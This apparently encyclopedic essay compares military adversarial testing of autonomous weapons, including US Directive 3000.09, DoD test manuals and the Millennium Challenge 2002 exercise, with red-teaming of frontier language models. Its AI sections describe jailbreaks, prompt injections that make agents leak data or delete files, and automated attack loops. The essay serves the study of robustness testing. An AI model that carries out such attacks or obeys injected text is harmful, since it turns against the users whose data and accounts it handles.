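# Adversarial testing of military autonomy and red-teaming of frontier AI models compared

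## Testing a system against an opponent who adapts

Adversarial testing means finding out how a system fails by acting as an opponent who wants it to fail. Armed forces test weapons and vehicles this way, including those that fly, steer or pick out targets with little or no human control. Developers do much the same with large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce and act on text, such as those behind chatbots. The developers have people and other programs try to get a model to give help it should refuse, or to work for a stranger instead of its user. The most capable current models are called frontier models.

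Testers of military autonomy and red-teamers of frontier AI models both have to plan for opponents who adapt, which most engineers do not. An engineer who checks a bridge against wind can count on next year's wind behaving roughly like last year's. An enemy air force or a persistent hacker learns what the system handles well and tries something else. Testers therefore have to account for methods that nobody has used yet, but they can try only the ones they think of.

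### Developmental and operational tests

Militaries use test and evaluation to establish what a system can do and how it fails, before and after fielding. In the United States it has two main parts, developmental and operational testing. AcqNotes' *Development Test and Evaluation*, a reference page on defence procurement, explains that contractors and the government carry out developmental testing before initial production, chiefly to verify that a design meets its technical specification. The government alone carries out operational testing. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, says the purpose of operational testing is to evaluate whether a system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions before full-rate production or deployment.

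Congress has put the second kind of test into law. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is fit for use in combat "by typical military users". Both phrases matter because a radar can meet its full specification on the manufacturer's test range and still be useless to a tired nineteen-year-old operator whose enemy is jamming it.

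A realistic combat test needs an enemy. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that governs these tests, requires testers to use current intelligence to expose the system to the full range of threats it can expect in its lifetime: physical attack, cyberattack, electronic interference and, explicitly, AI-based threats. A separate directive on autonomous weapons adds a requirement about adaptive adversaries.

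How tough the enemy is in a test depends partly on who runs the test. Before 1971 the services' testing agencies often answered to the organisations developing the systems, according to the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body. That year the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the services to give the work to field commands independent of developers and eventual users. Congress added a central office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 because, according to an earlier GAO report, conflicts of interest had led to inadequate testing and new systems had performed poorly once in service. By law the Director can advise the Secretary of Defense directly without anyone's approval, is independent of the officials who buy weapons, and may only advise on developmental testing. The legal independence remains, though GAO notes that in May 2025 the Secretary ordered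 the office to drop functions that the law does not require and to cut its civilian staff.

### The red team, from war games to language models

A red team plays the opponent and tries to make the system under test fail. The colour comes from an early nineteenth-century Prussian war game, developed by Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son, in which blue pieces stood for the Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term from there to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the American government in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States.

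The military has since widened its use of "red team" beyond playing the enemy. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, written in 2003 by a task force of the Pentagon's scientific advisers, includes devil's advocates, who challenge their own organisation's assumptions. Their work is useful but doesn't require testing a weapon, so the narrower sense of playing the enemy is the relevant one here. An American joint experiment called J9901 used a red team in this sense. The organisers wanted to expose new concepts for attacking an enemy's ballistic missiles to an adaptive enemy, so they had the red team design a future missile force and work out counters to the blue side's attacks. John Sandoz, who led the red team, later argued for using red teams throughout the development of a concept, within a disciplined process of interaction between red and blue.

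Computer security took up the idea in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency began sending teams to probe classified systems. By the 1990s companies were hiring "tiger teams" for similar work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology now defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate adversarial attacks on an organisation's systems, according to the Washington radio station WTOP (2026). Security specialists also developed two practices that *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats as core to red-teaming. One is the threat model, a statement of the opponent's goals, knowledge, access and resources. The other is adversary emulation, in which the team copies the methods of a realistic attacker instead of attacking in whatever way is easiest.

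The term "red-teaming" is recent in AI. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in the field knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then. A few laboratories had started earlier. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe red-teaming models of three sizes at the AI company Anthropic, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They released 38,961 attacks for others to study. Models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they grew. The other types, including a plain model and one with only written instructions to be harmless, showed no such trend. By 2026 the method had moved on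 from chatbots to machines that act in the world. *RedPhys* (2026), for example, is a red-teaming platform for physical-world models and agents.

The AI field adopted the term "red-teaming" faster than the procedures behind it. Sinha and colleagues recorded which stages of an attack researchers had reported in 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported the stage before an engagement, when a cyber team settles the terms of the test, and no cyber paper reported an attack on an AI component. Some critics doubt the practice of AI red-teaming itself.

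### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and what the attacker knows

Two attacks on language models recur throughout the field. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input that gets the model to give help it is meant to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker other than the user plants text in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the text diverts the model from the user's task to the attacker's.

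*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) explains that jailbreaks usually concern content that could harm the public, while prompt injections harm particular users. An injection may make an assistant send private data to a stranger, delete files or write unauthorised emails, but only if the assistant has access to the data, files or mailbox. The risk therefore grows as developers turn chatbots into agents, which use tools and act over many steps.

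Testers of both attacks report an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or tasks in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. The two shares can differ widely. If an attack works in 5 per cent of independent attempts, an attacker who may try 20 times on each task will fail every time on about 36 per cent of tasks (0.95^20) and succeed on the other 64 per cent. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one can badly misjudge the defence.

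The rate also depends on the attacker's access, which Nasr and colleagues divide into three levels. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each small change of input changes the output. At the middle level, the attacker sees the model's numerical scores for possible outputs but not its parameters. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the finished answer, roughly as a member of the public does in a chat window. In the threat model, these levels describe what the opponent knows and can reach. As for the opponent's resources, Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power because they want to learn whether a defence works at all. By their standard, a defence that can be broken with a day of computing on rented processors does not offer real security.

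### The attack loop

The idea of using one language model to attack another dates from early 2022. Until then, testers had mostly written their test questions by hand, which limited their number and variety. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), working mainly at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a "red" model write questions for a chatbot of 280 billion parameters. A classifier trained to recognise offensive text then judged the chatbot's replies.

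An untrained red model generated half a million questions, of which 18,444, or 3.7 per cent, drew offensive replies. Perez and colleagues then tried to improve the red model. In the most aggressive version, they used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, and rewarded the red model whenever the chatbot's reply was offensive. The failure rate passed 40 per cent, but 78 per cent of the questions shared a single word, because the red model had settled on one pattern that worked. A high attack success rate may therefore come from a single weakness exploited thousands of times. A milder setting, with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, produced questions about as varied and difficult as those of paid human adversaries.

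Automated red-teaming now generally follows a loop that Nasr and colleagues divide into four steps. The attacker proposes a batch of candidate attacks, scores each by running it against the system and seeing how close it comes to the goal, selects the best, and updates how it proposes new ones. In reinforcement learning, the update changes the attacking model's parameters. In a genetic search, a language model rewrites the selected attacks. Gradient methods use the target's parameters to calculate which changes in wording should help, though Nasr and colleagues find these methods unreliable on text. A human attacker follows the same four steps, reading the system's refusal and revising the attack.

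An adaptive attacker studies the particular defence and changes method to defeat it. The loop makes this possible, provided the scores come from the system with its defence switched on. A tester who replays a fixed list of old attacks carries out only the scoring step, and Nasr and colleagues blame this habit for the good results of many published defences that later failed. If a program does the scoring, the attacker may learn to fool that program instead of the target, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

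The same loop is much easier to repeat with an AI model than with a military system. One well-known gradient method takes 500 rounds of 512 model queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to find a string of 20 tokens (words or fragments of words). Military testers can't fly 256,000 sorties against a new aircraft, but they can run the loop in simulation, where the result is only as good as the simulator, or run it a few times in the field with skilled people as the red side.

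### What a test can establish about the worst case

The effect of leaving opponents out of a test can be put exactly. Let A be the set of all opponents the system might meet, with their tactics, and let T be the part of A that the testers try. For each opponent a, let s(a) be the probability that the system succeeds against a. Its worst-case robustness over any set of opponents X, written R(X), is the lowest value of s(a) among them. Then

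R(T) ≥ R(A).

The most damaging opponent in T also belongs to A, so the worst result over A is at least as bad as the worst result over T. Adding opponents to a test can therefore only lower R(T) or leave it unchanged. A test that covers only part of A either overstates worst-case robustness or measures it correctly.

Suppose a system beats three tested opponents in 98, 95 and 90 per cent of trials, but would beat a fourth, untested opponent in only 10 per cent. Its true worst-case win rate is then 10 per cent or lower, so the lowest test result overstates it by at least 80 percentage points. Running ten times as many trials against the same three opponents would make their figures more precise but would not correct this error.

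An average would make the problem even harder to see. If opponents turned up at random and only one in a hundred used the fourth method, with the others split evenly among the first three, the system would win about 93.5 per cent of its encounters. That figure is sensible for faults that arise by chance, but not for an enemy who can choose. An enemy who discovers the fourth method will use it every time, and the system will then win one encounter in ten.

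The inequality holds for true probabilities, and a short run of bad luck can push a measured rate below the true one. It also assumes that the system could really meet every tested opponent. A laboratory that gives its red team the model's parameters, when no outsider will ever have them, has tested an opponent outside A and may understate robustness. Who belongs in A has to be decided in the threat model and cannot be calculated. Even so, one successful attack by a plausible opponent proves a weakness, while no number of failed attacks rules out a better attacker. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

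### No failures in n trials

A clean record does justify a limited claim, and a rule of thumb called the rule of three gives its size. Suppose a system goes through n independent trials without failing, and let p be its true chance of failing in any one of them. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p) to the power of n. The largest p that remains credible, by the usual 95 per cent standard, is the one at which the clean run would have had a probability of just 5 per cent:

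(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent (2.95 by the exact formula). After 3,000, it could still be as high as one in a thousand. The approximation is rougher with few trials. For n = 10 it gives 30 per cent, but the exact figure is 26 per cent.

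These bounds become very small for an AI model, which can take half a million test questions, but they rest on two assumptions that an adaptive opponent breaks. Each trial must come from the same source as the encounters to which the bound will apply, and the trials must be independent of one another. Perez and colleagues state the first condition when they say that, if no test case draws a harmful reply, the tester has evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". In their tests, the same chatbot failed on 3.7 per cent of questions from one red model and on over 40 per cent from another that had been trained to attack it. The failure rate depended on the attacker as well as the chatbot, so a bound calculated from the first attacker's questions would not have held against the second.

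A lack of independence between trials is harder to notice. A thousand questions built on one pattern may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent trials, and so may thirty sorties against one pilot who always opens with the same manoeuvre. A clean run by last month's version of a system is also weak evidence about a version with new software. The Department of Defense instruction requires military testers to review earlier data that later changes in hardware or software may have affected.

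A system can pass every trial and still lose badly to one kind of opponent. After 300 trials without a failure against a random mix of opponents, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent. That bound allows for an opponent who defeats the system nine times out of ten, provided he makes up no more than about 1.1 per cent of the mix. Once he learns that he wins, he will seek more encounters, and the failure rate will rise.

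### Three problems in one example

The system that wins 98, 95 and 90 per cent of its trials against three opponents, but only 10 per cent against a fourth, illustrates the problems that military testers and AI developers share.

Opponent coverage is how much of the range of plausible opponents and tactics a test includes. Whoever chose the three opponents may have based the choice on the available intelligence, the budget, the red team's skills or a wish for a good result. The test left out the fourth opponent, and the testers could not have learned this from the three results.

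There may have been no fourth opponent on the day of the test. The third opponent lost 90 of his 100 trials but won ten. If he can study those ten wins, work out what they had in common and return, he may become the fourth opponent. A test that ends after his hundred trials measures him at his weakest. Testing against an opponent who adapts means letting him return and deciding how often he may do so, how much he may know about the defence and who pays.

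The developers learn from the test too. They can train the system on the three opponents until it beats each of them in 99 per cent of trials. The worst tested result then rises from 90 to 99 per cent, but the fourth opponent still wins nine times out of ten. This is overfitting to known attacks, in which the system resists the attacks used in its development but remains vulnerable to others. Testers can detect it with a held-out attack, which they keep from the developers to measure resistance to something new. If they had held back the fourth opponent, they would have seen the system win 99 per cent of trials against each of the other three and 10 per cent against the fourth. Once the developers train against the fourth opponent, it becomes a known attack, and the testers need a fifth for the next measurement.

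## United States rules for testing autonomous weapons against adaptive adversaries

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and it requires the armed forces to test them against an enemy who adapts. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced the original policy. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive covers both kinds but excludes cyber weapons, mines and unarmed vehicles.

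The directive sets the goal. In December 2024, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued two manuals that set out procedures, and in September 2025 the department's developmental testers issued a non-binding guidebook.

### What "sufficient confidence" demands

The 2023 directive requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2012 version also mentioned adaptive adversaries, but it said that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons functioned against them, and it didn't include the phrase about countermeasures. Both changes bring the requirement closer to what a test can show. "Realistic and practicable" limits the opponents to those an enemy could actually field, which is roughly the set A in the earlier inequality. However, the 2023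 directive's chapter on testing still aims to "ensure" that weapons function against adaptive adversaries.

The Department of Defense directive does not define "sufficient" numerically. Before a weapon enters formal development, senior officials must check that its test plans are rigorous enough for the harm it could do if it attacked the wrong target or came under an outsider's influence. The directive leaves the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to pursue minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. By the rule of three, a threshold of one failure in a thousand would require about 3,000 trials without a failure, and few programmes can fire that many missiles.

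The directive is stricter about what counts as a failure. It includes failures caused by jamming, decoys, false signals and other enemy countermeasures, as well as software errors and human mistakes. A programme office therefore can't disregard a miss just because a decoy caused it.

The directive relies mostly on steps taken after the first round of tests to deal with an enemy who changes tactics. Testers must confirm that they can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI on new data, so that the armed forces can answer a new tactic with new software. The services must also watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for further testing. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs fresh approval if the countermeasures expected from the enemy differ substantially from those the officials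 considered before. This rule does not cover an unmodified weapon facing an enemy who has changed tactics, so further testing in that case depends on someone noticing the change.

Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. In both cases the weapon must still be tested, however the department buys it. But a waiver removes the review in which three senior officials would check that the testing happened and that it included possible enemy action.

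The directive has no rule against testing only with attacks that the developers already know.

### Test data that developers never see

One of the two manuals comes much closer to such a rule. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, separates the data behind an AI model into four sets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Do developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
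| Training | Teaches the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checks how well the model is learning and guides adjustments to the training process | Yes |
| Test | Measures what the finished model can and can't do | Yes; they share it with the testers |
| Independent test | Measures performance under operational conditions, including unfamiliar ones | No |

The independent set must not share any examples with the other three. It must represent real operations and include both familiar material and examples from outside the range of the training data. The testing organisations must withhold it from the developers. The programme manager must give testers the training data and the model's technical specifications, and the testers are to help shape contracts so that they can also obtain the model's trained parameters. This can give government testers close to white-box access to the system.

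The independent set can expose overfitting, as a held-out attack does. If a vehicle-recognition program scores 96 per cent on the shared test set and 71 per cent on the independent one, the 25-point gap is a rough measure of how far its developers have fitted it to their own pictures.

A hidden test set becomes less useful each time testers explain where a model failed, because its developers learn something about the set. Testers therefore have to keep adding new examples. The Department of Defense requires withholding the data but is less strict about expanding the set. The manual lists expanding the independent set as something testing "may include", and planning documents "should" define it. A test strategy must at least describe how the testers will maintain the set.

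A dataset also can't react to the system being tested, however much new data is added. An enemy who sees that netting has failed to hide a tank will try paint, heat or a plywood copy. The manual partly makes up for this through live fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage it can do. Testers must include attacks on the AI itself, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from, and evasion, in which he disguises something so that the model gets it wrong. The list widens opponent coverage by naming kinds of attack that a programme might otherwise skip, but the test planners decide how hard the attackers should try and how often they may come back.

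The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, and it "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". The department plans to extend it when test procedures for those types mature. For now it covers a camera system trained on labelled pictures of vehicles, but not a program that learned to manoeuvre by trial and reward, or a language model that drafts plans for a staff officer. If either of the last two is part of an armed system, Directive 3000.09 still requires testing, but the testers have no matching procedure for hidden data.

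The exclusion has a decent technical reason. In supervised learning, each example has a right answer, so testers can score a model on a hidden set of examples. When a program acts over many steps, each action changes what it sees next, so testing it requires an environment and an opponent rather than a fixed list of examples. The manual therefore leaves out systems for which an adaptive opponent matters a great deal.

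### Cooperative tests and adversarial tests

The other manual, the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), does provide for opponents who act. It incorporates a 2018 memorandum on testing the cybersecurity of new systems. It applies two kinds of test to every type of threat, from hacking and jamming to missiles and nerve agents.

In a cooperative test, the testers work openly with the system's owner and agree on the conditions. They then try to defeat the system's protective features and look for weaknesses that could wreck a mission. They can start early, on single components and prototypes. In an adversarial test, a military unit uses the system to carry out its mission while an opposing force attacks as the enemy would. The testers also learn whether operators notice the attack, how they respond and how long they take to recover.

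The cooperative test works best before the adversarial test, because attackers can use in the second what they found in the first. The Department of Defense tells operational testers to exploit known and newly discovered weaknesses to disrupt the mission while users are carrying it out. A cooperative test might show that a maintenance laptop can alter a drone's navigation data. The adversarial test would then show whether an attacker can do so during a sortie, and whether the crew notices the change before the drone is lost.

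The head start also makes the test more realistic, because a foreign intelligence service may study a weapon for years, while a test team has weeks. If the team started without access and failed, a reader of its report couldn't tell whether the system was strong or the team had too little time. Giving the team access at the start removes some of that doubt.

For cyber tests, the manual sets out three starting positions for the attacker: no access, virtual access only, and both virtual and physical access. Testers must try each one that applies to the system. Cyber teams must also be free to explore within the limits of safety, law and the test plan. When a live attack would be too expensive or impractical, the organisers may use a "white card", which declares that a simulated event has taken place. They must report every white card and its effect on the results. This is wise because each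 card replaces an observation with an assumption.

These provisions come closer to testing against an adaptive opponent than anything in the rules on datasets. A human team can change its approach in response to the system's behaviour, and its attacks can surprise the developers. The weakness is that the department requires programmes to repeat cooperative testing for each acquisition decision, but requires them to repeat adversarial testing only on some acquisition routes. On the others, programmes can choose whether to test the repaired system against a team that has learned from its earlier attacks.

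Certification requirements for red teams are also uneven. Cyber red teams that work on the department's networks need certification from the National Security Agency, and teams that test resistance to jamming need it from their military service. The manual calls for experts in AI-based threats but not for a certified AI red team. The SABER programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is meant to help fill that gap.

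### Validating a simulated enemy

The enemy in a test is nearly always a stand-in, such as a jammer built to behave like a foreign one, pilots flying another air force's tactics, or a computer model. Validating a stand-in means checking that it resembles the real threat closely enough for its intended use, and accrediting it means officially accepting it for that use.

Under the Department of Defense's manual on survivability and lethality, the group that plans the testing begins by asking an intelligence organisation to analyse the threats to the system, help develop material for the test and identify criteria for accrediting the stand-ins for those threats. The test plan must describe the threats that the team will portray and, where applicable, their validation. For programmes under the Director's oversight, the testers submit the plan at least 30 days before the test and the Director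 reviews it. After the test, they report any difference between the planned threats and those they used. A simulation that replaces a live test needs its own validation and accreditation.

Operational testers must represent the enemy's "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action". Requiring the most dangerous course is valuable because it focuses the test on the worst case rather than the average. Requiring validation makes this harder, because analysts can compare a simulated jammer with what they know of the real one, but they have nothing to compare with a tactic that nobody has used. A strict validation standard excludes enemies with impossible weapons, but it can also exclude a plausible enemy who does something new, which is the most important kind to include in an adaptive test. The manual partly addresses this by telling planners to consider families of threats when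 they lack details about a particular one.

The rules for AI-enabled systems put less emphasis on a realistic enemy. In Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense tells testers who combine live equipment with simulation to focus validation on how faithfully the simulation represents the American system and its environment. That passage doesn't mention the enemy's behaviour, so a simulator could pass validation with accurate aerodynamics and an unrealistically weak opponent.

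The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists "assumptions about adversary behavior that may not fully represent real-world threats" among the drawbacks of adversarial testing. It still recommends that testers probe a system repeatedly with varied attacks, adjusting them as they learn more about it. It also recommends building simulated enemies that use AI and checking that each layer of defence works. This adaptive probing is close to the attack loop used on language models, but the adversarial-testing chapter gives no number of rounds and no rule for when to stop.

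The guidebook suggests two ways to depend less on those assumptions. The first is to keep testing after fielding, with red teams that try to make the system fail in service. The Department of Defense's reasons are that the uses of such systems are often too complex to test completely beforehand and that many of the most serious failures are very rare. The second is to update test data regularly as threats change, which Manual 5000.101 leaves optional.

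The other is formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a design meets a specification in every state that a model of the system can enter. The proof avoids the problem with sampling because it covers every opponent whose moves the model can express. But large systems can require too much computation, and the guidebook warns that the method may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. The proof also omits any move that the modeller didn't imagine, so it still depends on an assumption about the enemy.

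### How strong was the opponent?

The directive and the two manuals address the realism of the opponent in several ways, but none of them sets a scale for the opponent's strength. The AI manual suggests measures of test adequacy, but these concern how far the test data differ from the training data and how well they match real operating conditions.

Cyber test reports come closest to measuring how much attacker effort a system withstood. The Department of Defense requires testers acting as attackers to record their time at the keyboard, the tools they used, the level of access they reached and the result of every activity, successful or not. An expert could use this log to judge how much effort the system withstood, but the department's manual sets no minimum effort and gives no method for turning the log into a grade that decision-makers could compare across programmes.

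A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a system has one fatal weakness, and a good team would find it at a steady average rate of once in 20 working days. The chance that the team finds nothing in t days is then

P(nothing found) = e^(−t/20).

The team misses the weakness in 78 per cent of five-day tests and 5 per cent of 60-day tests. Either test could be reported as "no critical weakness found", though readers learn almost nothing from that result after only five days. Recording the test's length isn't enough, because the miss rate also depends on the team's ability. A weaker team that would need 100 days on average to find the weakness still misses it in 55 per cent of 60-day tests.

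A useful statement of strength would therefore cover the team's skill as well as its time, access and number of chances to try again after seeing the defence. Skill is the hardest of these to measure. Testers could estimate it by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the system and counting how many the team finds, though none of the three documents calls for this.

### Speed and independent testing in late 2026

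Directive 3000.09 gives the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation duties that include overseeing realistic test standards for autonomous weapons and setting standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding. The Director also approves test plans for the largest programmes. Cuts ordered in May 2025 limit the office to functions required by law, so they could affect any of these duties that rest on the directive alone. The Director has never had a veto under the directive, because he is not one of the officials who approve autonomous weapons for fielding.

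On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office published a report on a different office, the one in charge of the department's digital technology and AI. That office's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI remained incomplete. The council meant to coordinate them did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The plan matters for weapon testing because Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to follow it and uses its definition of "robust AI".

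GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about ten AI projects selected from more than 300. Some of these identify targets on the battlefield. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), from a public radio station in Arizona, reports that officials on six of the projects had identified risks in using them in an operational environment. Four said their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles, which come from a 2021 memorandum, are not binding. Ten hand-picked projects can't represent more than 300, so the survey doesn't show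 how common the uncertainty about monitoring is. The officials were also describing their own work, and the reported answers don't include how any project performed against an opponent.

The department's leaders want to move faster. According to KJZZ, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has repeatedly dismissed earlier caution about AI. In September 2026 he announced a new command for autonomous warfare. The department's 2026 AI strategy also prioritizes speed, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

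A serious argument for fielding autonomous weapons early is that an adaptive enemy makes test results go out of date. A drone that spends three years in testing may have excellent results against jammers that the enemy has since replaced. Early fielding also shows developers what real opponents do, which no simulated enemy can fully reproduce, and quick software updates are themselves a defence. The directive's requirement that weapons be quick to reprogram is consistent with part of this argument, as is the guidebook's call for testing throughout a system's life.

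An adaptive enemy will look for weaknesses that the developers missed, so independent testers should look for them first. A hidden dataset is of little use if the office that wants the programme to pass also controls it. Required checks can miss many problems even without an enemy. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas in which specialists examined flight-test plans for an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The plans had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the specialists found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. If such problems were first discovered in combat, people would die and the enemy would learn about the problems too.

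The two positions are easier to reconcile before fielding than their advocates suggest, because a small independent team with early access can run cooperative tests while the developers are still building, without necessarily adding much to the schedule. GAO itself told the department that filling the vacant posts would help it adopt AI faster. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI".

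The conflict is harder to avoid after fielding. Earlier trials are weak evidence about new software, so a force that updates its software every month to answer new enemy tactics needs a permanent staff of testers who can prepare new attacks and hidden data just as often. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to address the staffing of its Responsible AI Division, but officials in the AI office had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while the office was being reorganised.

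## Millennium Challenge 2002 and the limits placed on an opposing force

American rules on autonomous weapons leave test planners to decide how hard an opposing force may try. This decision is most difficult when the opposing force wins early and the organisers still have other things to test. That happened in Millennium Challenge 2002, the largest joint experiment the American military had run. On the fourth day, the opposing force sank much of the American fleet in a simulation. The organisers put most of the ships back and gradually took over the opposing force's decisions.

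### Purpose, size and cost

Congress ordered the experiment. U.S. Joint Forces Command, which worked on how the separate services should fight together, ran it from 24 July to 15 August 2002. More than 13,500 service members took part, some with real ships, aircraft and vehicles at nine sites and others at 17 simulation sites. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, puts the cost at $250 million. His account draws on interviews with most of the senior officials and on the command's 752-page final report.

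The command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", a concept for settling conflicts in weeks rather than the usual months. The concept relied partly on "operational net assessment", an intelligence process meant to show how an enemy's forces, politics and economy fitted together and how the enemy would react to each American move. It also included "effects-based operations", which combined force with diplomatic and economic pressure.

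The scenario was set in 2007, in an unstable Middle Eastern country where a rogue commander held half the territory. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led the American side, Blue, with a team of 350. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the rogue commander and led the opposing force, Red, with a team of 90. A control group refereed the exercise.

Van Riper already distrusted the command's experiments. In an experiment the year before, the referees had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The command then told Congress that the experiment had supported its concepts. When Van Riper objected, he was promised that the next one would be honest and free. Just before Millennium Challenge, General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, said publicly that the opposing force "has the ability to win here".

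### The strike of 27 July

Blue gave Red until the morning of 27 July to meet eight demands. Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, writes that he had tried twice to open talks, concluded that Blue would attack anyway and decided to strike first. To avoid discussing his plans by radio, he sent sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal aircraft with lights. On 26 July about two-thirds of the aircraft in his plan flew a rehearsal over land, and Blue didn't react.

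The next day Red fired missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. The attack overwhelmed Aegis, the radar system that tracks incoming missiles and directs fire against them. Zenko counts 19 ships sunk, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Van Riper recalled that the attack took five or perhaps ten minutes.

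The control group counted far fewer losses, ruling that Blue had lost four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, the controllers had worked backwards from the number of ships Blue needed to continue. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience had assessed the simulation's results separately and found much heavier losses. The testers later discovered that the simulation had not let Blue shoot down air-launched missiles, so the officer removed every hit by such missiles from his count, which lowered his total by one ship.

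### The restart and the new rules

Kernan had soldiers and Marines waiting in North Carolina and California to practise a forced landing, a central part of the experiment, so he had the control group refloat the virtual ships. "I didn't have a lot of choice," he told Zenko. Bell's side used what it had learned to repel Red's later attacks.

On 29 July the exercise director began sending orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Van Riper told his team to obey them and stepped down to become an adviser. The control group forbade Red to fire on Blue's troop transports and made it place its air defences in the open. Messages that Van Riper copied into his report instructed Red's missile crews to turn on their radars and absorb the expected strikes. If the strikes didn't clear a path for the landing, the controllers would switch off the surviving defences.

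The controllers scripted more of Red's actions as the exercise went on. On 5 August, Blue couldn't gather enough forces to attack four disputed islands, so the controllers had Red surrender two of them. Blue's sensors had also failed to find Red's commander in the simulation. The controllers scripted his location each day until Blue's special forces killed him, as planned, on 9 August.

Van Riper concluded that the result was "preordained from at least 31 July". The command's final report, which became public in 2010, largely supports this. Zenko quotes its statement that the controllers restricted Red until "the end state was scripted", which ensured a Blue victory. Van Riper and the command therefore agree that the exercise was scripted but disagree about why.

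### The organisers' reasons

*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), the transcript of a Pentagon briefing a month after the event, gives the organisers' case. Kernan said that Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. The command mainly wanted to see how a headquarters gathered information, planned and passed on orders, which required certain events to take place. It had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours because the forces needed them for real operations. If Red had contaminated the landing area with a lasting chemical, a real commander would have waited or landed elsewhere, but Kernan had neither the time nor another training ground.

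He also gave technical reasons for the naval defeat. Busy commercial shipping confined the real ships to set training lanes, and the simulation copied their positions. This put the virtual fleet within sight of the enemy's shore, whereas the Navy would normally have stayed beyond the horizon. Staff had also switched off the virtual ships' self-defence systems because these were attacking civilian traffic. The 19 sinkings are therefore poor evidence of how a real fleet would have fared. The retired officer's correction doesn't settle the matter because it dealt only with air-launched missiles.

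None of this explains why Blue was surprised by the attack. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, told reporters that operational net assessment was supposed to warn of such an attack and had "failed". Bell had sensed something was coming, but his staff had not. A Blue intelligence summary of 15 July had described Red aircraft that appeared to be training to hit an important American ship at almost the same time as surface-launched missiles.

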